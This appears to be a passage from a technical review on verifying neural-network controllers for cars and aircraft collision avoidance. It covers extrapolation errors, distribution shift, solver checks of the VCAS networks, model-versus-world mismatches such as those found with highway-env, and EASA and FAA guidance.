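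Tepakbong, Zhou and Zhou (2025), in *Super-fast Rates of Convergence for Neural Network Classifiers*, give conditions under which a classifier's error falls quickly as the number of training examples, *n*, grows. If few examples have nearly random labels, the error can fall almost as fast as 1/*n*. If one class is clearly more likely than the other for every example, the error can fall as fast as any chosen power of 1/*n*, provided that the class probabilities vary smoothly enough with the input.

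A rule always gives the same label for the same state, so it meets the theorem's condition on randomness. But for tanh and sigmoid networks, the theorem also requires the expected label to change smoothly with the input, and a rule's label changes abruptly at the threshold. Both conditions can hold only if the data leave a gap around the threshold. Distances drawn uniformly from 0 to 200 metres leave no gap. Engineers could create one by discarding examples near the threshold, but they would have no data where the decision matters most. The theorem also bounds an average over inputs, so even a fast convergence rate would not rule out wrong decisions within a small range of distances.

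### Beyond the training range

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) reports that, outside the training range, ReLU networks quickly become linear along any direction from the origin. The proof covers two-layer networks in an idealized form of training, and experiments showed the same behaviour with other depths, widths and training settings.

Suppose the car's network learned the braking threshold perfectly up to 30 m/s and extends it linearly at higher speeds. The table shows what happens if the car, starting at the learned threshold, accelerates for one period and then brakes fully.

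| Speed | True threshold | Learned threshold | Shortfall | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 111.35 m | 111.35 m | 0 m | 0 m/s |
| 35 m/s | 147.35 m | 144.85 m | 2.5 m | 5 m/s |
| 40 m/s | 188.35 m | 178.35 m | 10 m | 10 m/s |
| 50 m/s | 285.35 m | 245.35 m | 40 m | 20 m/s |

No test within the training range would reveal this error, which is always on the dangerous side because a curve that bends upwards lies above its tangent. The shortfall is (*v* − 30)²/(2*b*), so the impact speed equals the amount by which the car's speed exceeds the training range, however strong its brakes are.

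Other activation functions fail differently. When Rocha and colleagues trained a sigmoid network on *x*² between −3 and 3, its output levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the true value is 36 at 6 and −6. The output of a GELU network kept growing in both directions, but only linearly, and at *x* = 200 it was about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

Networks extrapolate well when the rule has the same form as the network. Rocha and colleagues note that a ReLU network trained on |*x*| can extrapolate the function with almost no error, because it consists of two straight lines and the training data include the bend. Engineers can therefore give the car's network *v*² as an extra input, which makes the threshold a linear function of its inputs. A simpler precaution is to brake whenever the speed is outside the training range. Comparing the outputs of several trained networks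 is a less reliable way to detect errors. On another test function, Rocha and colleagues found that groups of networks gave similar but wrong outputs far from the data.

### States that the controller makes common

A controller that tries to make progress uses up spare distance, so it spends much of its time near the boundary between accelerating and braking. Suppose a car starts 60 metres from an obstacle at 20 m/s, accelerates whenever the exact rule allows, and otherwise brakes fully. It makes 17 decisions before stopping 5 centimetres from the obstacle, eight of them within a metre of the distance threshold for accelerating. Only about 2% of states drawn evenly from 0 to 100 metres and 0 to 30 m/s are that close to the threshold. A network that copies this controller would therefore face the hardest decisions far more often than it would in an evenly sampled test.

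A safety filter can cause a similar shift. Vamsi and colleagues trained one of their race-car controllers to imitate an expert planner on an empty track. When the filter overrides a command, the car enters states that the expert would rarely visit, so the researchers disturbed some of the expert's actions during data collection to add unusual states to the training set.

When the labels come from an analytic rule, engineers can run the trained network in simulation, record the states it visits, label them with the rule and train again. Retraining can change which states are common, so they need to repeat the process and test the final version on new runs.

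Random runs may still miss rare sequences, such as the gusts that endangered the airship in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, but a search can look for them directly. In *Safe and efficient aircraft guidance and control using neural networks*, Julian (2020) combines reinforcement learning with an analysis of the network's weights to find the most likely series of small input disturbances that leads to failure. The method works for image-based networks, which are too large for his proof methods.

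The shift can also help, since a controller may never reach the states where its advice is unsafe. Determining whether it reaches them requires a closed-loop analysis.

### The 2019 check of VCAS networks

In 2019, Julian and colleagues used a solver to search the entire input space of nine VCAS networks, including between grid points, for unsafe advisories. Each network had six hidden layers of 45 units. An advisory counted as an error if it was not "safeable" but another advisory was.

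The solver, Reluplex, accepts only regions with straight edges, so the team built the regions in five steps.

1. **Divide the climb rates.** Split the ownship's vertical speeds, from −100 to 100 feet per second, into 100 ranges, and use the worst speed in each.
2. **Find each advisory's unsafe region.** Collect the intruder positions that fail the "safeable" test, with the next advisory taking effect one second later.
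3. **Remove hopeless states.** Leave out every state in which all the advisories are unsafe.
4. **Straighten the edges.** Replace the curved edges with short straight lines, placed so that the unsafe region can only grow.
5. **Cut the region into slices.** Give each slice a short range of countdown values and straight upper and lower limits on the intruder's height. Each slice is one query.

The solver answered 42,032 queries in 11 hours and found an unsafe advisory in 3,957 of them, or 9.4%.

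| Network's advisory | Queries with an unsafe advisory |
|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 2,605 |
| Do not climb, or do not descend | 91 |
| Climb or descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | 340 |
| Strengthen to at least 1,500 ft/min | 510 |
| Strengthen to at least 2,500 ft/min | 411 |

The 9.4% is a share of queries, not of states or encounters, because the solver stops at the first unsafe input it finds in a slice.

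The straight edges do not seem to explain the failures. For the network used after "clear of conflict", the team repeated the check with line segments from 0.125 to 2 seconds long, and with unsafe regions that were slightly too small as well as slightly too large. They found 1,476 unsafe advisories every time.

The study is less informative about whether a low loss predicts safety, because Julian and colleagues gave no agreement rate for these networks and judged from plots that the networks represented the table well. They also didn't report how many of the unsafe advisories came from the table. A closer fit would remove errors that training introduced but keep any already in the table. Looking up the table's advisory at each of the 3,957 inputs would help to distinguish these two kinds of error.

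Two examples suggest that both kinds may be present. In one, the network advised "clear of conflict" across a large area where the intruder was close in height and little time remained. An area that large looks more like a fault in the policy than a slightly misplaced boundary, and Julian and colleagues recommended refining both the policy and the network. In the other, the unsafe regions for climbing and descending met at a single point. No other advisory was safe nearby, so the network could pass the check only by switching between the two advisories at exactly that point.

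Many of the unsafe advisories lay on boundaries like this one. Julian and colleagues considered the requirement too strict for any network and proposed a new region, *safeable2*, in which at least two advisories are safeable, so the network can switch slightly early or late. A safety margin on the braking threshold serves the same purpose for the car.

### Held-out tests and safety margins

The best evidence that low loss can predict safe decisions comes from tests on states not used in training. Vamsi and colleagues trained one network to recognize safe states near obstacles and another for states near the track wall. The networks gave the right sign for 99.7% and 99.4% of states. The *false-safe rate*, the share of unsafe states that a network scores as safe, is more useful for judging safety. Vamsi and colleagues measured it at three margins (the score a state needed for approval).

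| Margin | False-safe rate, obstacles | False-safe rate, wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.70% | 1.81% |
| 0.1 | 0.076% | 0.038% |
| 0.2 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The rapid fall suggests that most of the errors were close to the boundary, where a margin can remove them. Large errors scattered across the state space would have remained despite the margin. Vamsi and colleagues used a margin of 0.2, the smallest they tested that left no false-safe states.

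The zero error rate is somewhat optimistic because they chose the margin on the same held-out states. A fresh sample would give a fairer estimate, but even if it had no errors among 2,600 unsafe states, for example, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 0.12%. The 200 safe episodes in the separate driving test at 4.0 m/s give an upper bound of about 1.5% on the failure rate per episode for similar layouts.

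Results for other systems vary with the difficulty of the problem. Even with true labels, Yang and Sibai's barriers allowed more collisions on the quadrotor than on the simpler systems. Derajić reports that learned reachability functions avoided collisions better than geometric and hand-designed methods, in simulation and on real ground and flying robots. The advantage was greatest when the controller planned only a short way ahead or the obstacles moved. These results show that learned safety functions can work well on new states, but they don't establish an upper limit on the functions' error.

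### A bound on the largest error

Suppose engineers could prove an error bound for a particular network, so that across the whole input range the learned threshold is never more than a stated distance from the true one. They could then rule out unsafe decisions in that range by adding the distance to the learned threshold. The bound would hold however often each state occurs, so distribution shift within the range would not affect it.

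For the car, ordinary tests can supply the bound if engineers also know how steep the two functions can be. Suppose a network outputs a threshold *D̂*(*v*), and engineers test it at speeds spaced *δ* apart. No speed is more than *δ*/2 from a tested one, so

$$\max_v|\hat D(v)-D(v)|\le \max_{\text{tested } v}|\hat D(v)-D(v)|+(\hat L+L)\frac{\delta}{2}$$

where *L* and *L̂* are the steepest slopes of the true and learned thresholds. Up to 30 m/s, *L* is 6.7 metres per m/s. Suppose *L̂* is at most 8, which engineers can establish from the network's weights, and the largest tested error is 0.3 metres. Tests every 0.1 m/s then give a bound of about 1.04 metres, while tests every 0.01 m/s reduce it to 0.37 metres. The finer grid needs only 3,001 tests. The same number of values for each of five inputs would require about 2 × 10¹⁷ tests, so a larger controller needs a solver that can bound the error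 over whole regions at once.

Vamsi and colleagues prove a limit on how far one step of a simplified version of their filter can depart from the command that exact models would give. This limit also depends on the largest errors in the learned motion model, controller and barrier, and in their slopes. Their measurements of the motion model's errors are medians and percentiles. After one second, for example, 95% of its position errors were no more than 14.1 centimetres. The remaining 5% could be much larger, so the limit can't be calculated from these measurements.

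For aircraft, Christensen and colleagues derive a similarly strict requirement from the ACAS Xu standards. The system's output must match the table at every grid point. They distinguish this from an average-accuracy target, which a network could meet while giving wrong advice at some points. Their Safety Net meets the requirement, but a network that receives unrounded measurements would need a bound that also covers the space between grid points.

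## Whether the model behind the labels and proofs matches the world

A network that matches its rule at every input is still unsafe if the rule describes the vehicle wrongly. The rule comes from a model of motion that specifies how hard the vehicle can brake, how often it makes decisions and what other vehicles may do. Engineers use the same model to label the training data, to write the property that a solver checks and often to build the run-time monitor. An error in the model affects all of these in the same way, so comparing them does not reveal it.

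### A car with weaker brakes

If worn tyres reduce the earlier car's real braking from 5 to 4 m/s², stopping from 20 m/s takes 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres instead of 40. The rule still labels every state between 40 and 50 metres safe, although no action can prevent a collision there.

| Distance at 20 m/s | Rule's label | Result of full braking at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 41 m | Safe | Hits the obstacle at 8.5 m/s |
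| 45 m | Safe | Hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s |
| 49 m | Safe | Hits the obstacle at 2.8 m/s |
| 51 m | Safe | Stops 1 m short |

The 54.35-metre threshold for accelerating is also wrong and should be about 65.4 metres. A car 55 metres from the obstacle that accelerates for one control period and then brakes fully hits it at about 9 m/s.

None of the earlier checks would catch this. The network could score 100% on fresh test states, because the same formula labels them. A solver could prove that the network never breaks the rule, and a shield would allow the fatal acceleration. The proof of the rule would still be valid, but only for a car with better brakes than the real one.

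Engineers can guard against weak brakes by assuming the lowest braking power they expect, though this requires longer following distances. Assuming low braking power is cautious only for the car they control, because a car in front is more dangerous when it can brake hard.

### The 2025 highway study

The highway study by Prebet and colleagues uses both assumptions. It began with a challenge from the ABZ conference, whose organizers supplied a written specification, a simulator called highway-env and some trained controllers. The study compares a model with a simulator rather than a real road, but it shows in detail how two descriptions of the same car can differ.

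The model has two cars in a single lane. The controlled car makes a decision at least every *T* seconds, while the other car may change its acceleration at any time. The controlled car can always brake at *b*ₘᵢₙ or more, and the other car may brake at up to *b*ₘₐₓ. If the controlled car is behind, at position *x*ₑ and speed *v*ₑ, and the other is at *x*ₒ and *v*ₒ, the state is safe when

$$x_e+\frac{v_e^2}{2b_{\min}}+L<x_o+\frac{v_o^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

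where *L* is the length of a car. In words, if both cars braked now, the controlled car would stop without touching the other. Take 4 and 5 m/s² as example values for *b*ₘᵢₙ and *b*ₘₐₓ. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the controlled car needs 50 metres to stop and the other may need only 40, so the gap between them must exceed 10 metres. Holding speed for another half second requires 10 metres more.

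If the controlled car is in front, it escapes by accelerating. To an observer moving at the speed limit, both cars seem to roll backwards, and speeding up to the limit looks like braking to a stop, so the same reasoning gives the second rule, with accelerations in place of braking. Prebet and colleagues proved that under these rules the cars never collide, however long the trip lasts. The proof does not cover lane changes.

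When they turned to the simulator, they found that it differed from the specification in several ways.

| | Specification | Simulator | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Brake" action | Slows the car | Lowers a target speed, which may still exceed the car's speed | Switched to direct control of acceleration and retrained |
| Braking power | May be as low as *b*ₘᵢₙ | Always the maximum | Tested with weaker brakes |
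| Other cars | May brake as hard as possible | Rarely brake hard | Added random emergency braking |
| Starting states | Any state from which the car can avoid a crash | Apparently only a small part of these | Drew 80% of starts from the proved safe set |
| Speeds | Between zero and the limit | Sometimes outside this range | Changed the speed limits in the shield's check |
| Motion | Continuous | Calculated in short steps | Repeated some crashes with finer steps |

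The first mismatch could make an action do the opposite of what its name suggests. If a car was travelling at 10 m/s with a target speed of 20 m/s, "brake" lowered the target to 15 m/s, so the car still sped up.

Prebet and colleagues report that the first retrained network, which had two layers of 256 units, never crashed in 1,000 simulated runs with ordinary traffic. The solver still found the violating regions described earlier. Those regions led to 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which braking would have prevented. The simulator moves other cars with a model designed for studying congestion, so the network's training included few emergency stops.

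Prebet and colleagues then tested the network with a run-time monitor that brakes as a fallback, and with a shield that picks the safe action the network ranks highest. All runs began in states that the proof covers. Each entry gives the average reward, followed by the share of 1,000 runs that ended in a crash.

| Traffic | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.63 / 0% | 16.72 / 0% | 17.63 / 0% |
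| Car ahead brakes hard, own brakes weak | 5.44 / 99.6% | 16.47 / 0% | 16.47 / 0% |

Both safeguards prevented the crashes, and the shield did so without lowering the reward in ordinary traffic. The proof does not guarantee these test results, because the simulator does not follow the proved model. A shield of this design normally acts only while the world matches its model, so the mismatch would have switched it off in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore relaxed that condition and checked only whether the current state was in the safe set.

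They trained a second network with two layers of 16 units. In each control period, other cars had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop. This network had no crashes in 1,000 runs behind hard-braking cars. But the solver found 11,059 violating regions when it checked the network with two to five cars on the road. Simulations started from these regions led to 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 when the car ahead braked hard.

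In 181 and 40 of these cases, respectively, the car would have crashed even under full braking, which the proof had ruled out. These crashes came from the simulator's use of the simplest step-by-step method, which assumes that a car keeps its starting speed throughout each step and so overestimates how far a braking car travels. A car braking at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s should stop after 40 metres, but this method gives 41 metres with steps of 0.1 seconds and 40.1 metres with steps of 0.01 seconds. Finer steps removed the false crashes under full braking, but almost all of the network's own crashes remained.

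Prebet and colleagues conclude that highway-env, as supplied, is not a reliable basis for training safe controllers. They treated the specification as correct throughout, but acknowledge that in other projects the model may be wrong instead. Only measurements from a real car could show which is wrong. Neither network passed verification, so the study supports using a monitor or shield more than letting these networks drive alone.

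### Sensors and pilots

The braking rule also assumes exact measurements. If a car travels at 21 m/s but its sensor reads 20, it needs 44.1 metres to stop, 4.1 more than the rule allows. Engineers can add a margin if they know the largest possible error.

That is harder for aircraft. Katz and colleagues explain that an intruder's transponder sends a rounded altitude, and that the ownship has to estimate bearing from small differences in the signal. Bearing errors tend to persist from one reading to the next, so averaging a few readings helps little. ACAS X allows for such errors by weighing several possible states, but most of the proofs described earlier assume one exact state. Julian and Kochenderfer's HCAS proof failed once they allowed for position errors.

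Real flights have exposed sensing problems that earlier work missed. A limited trial of TCAS revealed several faults in how it detected other aircraft. Later, a nine-month evaluation of ACAS Xa across the United States led to adjustments to its tracking software.

Pilots may also respond late or not at all, whereas TCAS assumes a response after five seconds. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with their TCAS advisory. Katz and colleagues attribute the collision partly to the system's dependence on fixed assumptions about behaviour. Procedures now require pilots to put the advisory first.

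ACAS X instead models the pilot as having a given probability of responding in each second. If that probability were one in five, the average delay would be about five seconds, but a third of pilots would still not have responded after five seconds, and 11% after ten. A proof that assumes a response within five seconds would not cover those cases.

### Other traffic

Every proof about an encounter assumes limits on what the other vehicle can do. In the two-car example, suppose the car in front can brake at 8 m/s² instead of the assumed 5. At 20 m/s, it then stops in 25 metres instead of 40, so the safe gap grows from 10 metres to 25. Engineers can test how much error of this kind a proof tolerates by widening the assumed limits until the proof fails, as Julian and Kochenderfer did for VCAS.

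Some encounters fall outside what a system is meant to handle. In January 2025, a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C. TCAS performed as intended, so a proof that it met its specification would not have prevented the collision. Katz and colleagues cite the accident as a reason to extend collision avoidance to helicopters with a new version, ACAS Xr.

The tables and networks each handle one intruder at a time, so several intruders at once create a different problem. ACAS X takes each advisory's worst score across all the intruders, then picks the advisory whose worst score is best. Suppose there is one intruder on each side, with these invented scores.

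| Advisory | Score for left intruder | Score for right intruder | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | −9 | −1 | −9 |
| Turn right | −1 | −9 | −9 |
| No turn | −4 | −4 | −4 |

The system advises no turn, so proofs that consider only one intruder don't apply to what the aircraft does, because a proof about the left intruder would rely on a right turn and a proof about the right intruder would rely on a left turn.

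When Prebet and colleagues checked the second network with more than one car ahead, they avoided a similar problem by assuming that each extra car was moving faster than the one behind it. This excludes a pile-up, in which the car in front hits something and stops far more abruptly than its brakes would allow.

### Rounding on the deployed computer

The network that engineers verify may also differ slightly from the one that runs in the vehicle. A flight computer may store the weights with fewer digits or add numbers in a different order. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, but 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. The errors in a small network are usually tiny, but they can change the advisory where two scores are almost equal. Rounding also caused the contradictory answers in the 2026 solver competition.

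A Safety Net could have this problem too. If a flight computer resolved a near-tie differently, the network could give a wrong advisory at a grid point with no stored correction. Repeating the whole check on the flight computer would address this. At the speeds Christensen and colleagues measured, a workstation would need less than a minute for HCAS and about half an hour for VCAS, so the check should be practical even on much slower hardware.

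The tool VeriPhy can generate monitor code with provably correct arithmetic. Prebet and colleagues tested the same kind of monitor in ordinary Python, without that guarantee.

### What a proof about a simplified world is worth

Critics argue that proofs like these transfer poorly to the real world. A proof covers only the symbols in its model, and nobody has a complete model of roads, weather and people. For example, the race car's hand-written barrier was exact only for a simpler vehicle.

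The essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* defends a narrower aim, which is to guarantee that the car does not cause accidents, provided that its sensors work and the other assumptions hold. This would not protect the car from a reckless driver in another car. The essay proposes running the car's software on a verified operating-system kernel and measuring how often the sensors fail. A simple program, proved correct, would block any command from the neural network that broke *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a published set of driving rules with formulas for safe distances.

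Commenters on the essay objected that roads can be slippery and that RSS assumes pedestrians behave reasonably. One argued that the central difficulty was getting from such a toy world to real outcomes, and that the essay had passed over it. The essay originally claimed that cars following RSS would only *have* accidents if their sensors were wrong. After this criticism, its author changed "have" to "cause", a much weaker claim. Another commenter expected that the blocking program would either be too strict for the car to drive well or permit actions that nobody could prove safe.

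The computer scientist Tom Dietterich wrote that "safety in an open world cannot be proved", because a car would have to recognize every kind of situation its designers had not foreseen. But he suggested the phrase "modulo assumptions" for a proof that holds if its stated assumptions do. Engineers could then measure progress by how far they shorten the list of assumptions. He recommended watching for anomalies and near misses after deployment, finding their causes and updating the design. He warned that budget cuts and staff turnover often weaken this work.

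In the braking example, monitoring can help only if it detects the weak brakes early enough. After half a second of full braking from 20 m/s, the model predicts a speed of 17.5 m/s, but the car with weak brakes is still travelling at 18 m/s, a difference a computer can easily detect. If the car began braking 45 metres from the obstacle, however, this detection comes too late, because the car is already braking as hard as it can. The car needs to test its brakes before it depends on them, as Feng and colleagues' adaptive shield does by updating its limits from measurements.

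Aircraft developers already test their assumptions in this way. The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters and used the data to correct its simulation tools. TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a report whenever they tell a pilot how to avoid another aircraft, and researchers collect these reports to look for faults.

The defence is therefore convincing for assumptions about the vehicle, which engineers can measure in advance. It is weaker for assumptions about other people, because an accident may be the first sign that such an assumption is false.

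### What aviation regulators ask for

The main European guidance on neural networks in aircraft is a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Its current version, Issue 02 of March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people (Level 1) or works together with them (Level 2). It sets objectives for *learning assurance*, the evidence that developers have trained and tested a network properly. Christensen and colleagues select three of these objectives and give their new numbers in the next version, Proposed Issue 03.

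| Issue 02 | What the developer has to show | Proposed Issue 03 |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | A numerical limit on how much worse the network may perform on new inputs | S-LM-06 and SU-LM-14 |
| LM-10 | That the trained network meets its requirements | SU-LM-11 |
| IMP-11 | That the network still meets them in the form that will run on the aircraft | SU-IMP-06 and SU-IMP-07 |

IMP-11 addresses the rounding problem by calling for separate verification of the deployed version. Christensen and colleagues argue that a Safety Net meets all three objectives because a program has compared it with the table at every grid point. Proposed Issue 03 splits LM-04 into a limit derived before testing and one confirmed afterwards. The full comparison supplies the confirmed limit, but Christensen and colleagues say that the limits statistical theory can provide before testing are still too loose for large networks.

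Meeting these objectives shows that the network matches its table, but the table may still not suit the real world. Whether it does is a question about the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. Developers can define this domain broadly, including weather and the pilot's reaction time, or as ranges for the network's inputs. Christensen and colleagues used input ranges, so their evidence does not cover any assumptions about pilots.

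EASA (2026) invited comments on Proposed Issue 03 until 12 August. The new version adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present. An uncrewed aircraft that used ACAS Xu to turn by itself would fit Level 3 better than the levels in Issue 02. EASA (2026) still described the issue as proposed in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities. In the same paper, EASA advises authorities to ask whether tests cover abnormal conditions and how the operator will detect unexpected behaviour after deployment. Answering these questions would come closer to checking the model against the world.

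Binding rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025 EASA published draft detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the specifications to each area of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA was still moving towards such requirements in September 2026. The agency has also not settled which methods it will accept. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines specify the tools developers should use to meet the objectives.

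Under its 2024 *Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is starting with individual applications and plans to develop broader standards from that experience. It works out what evidence each use requires, often through *issue papers*, which record how an applicant will show that a novel design is safe. In 2026 Christensen and colleagues still described the guidance from both agencies as initial. The FAA already has a technical standard for ACAS Xa, which looks up its decisions in a table, but Katz and colleagues expect neural networks to need new approval processes that consider the whole system around them.
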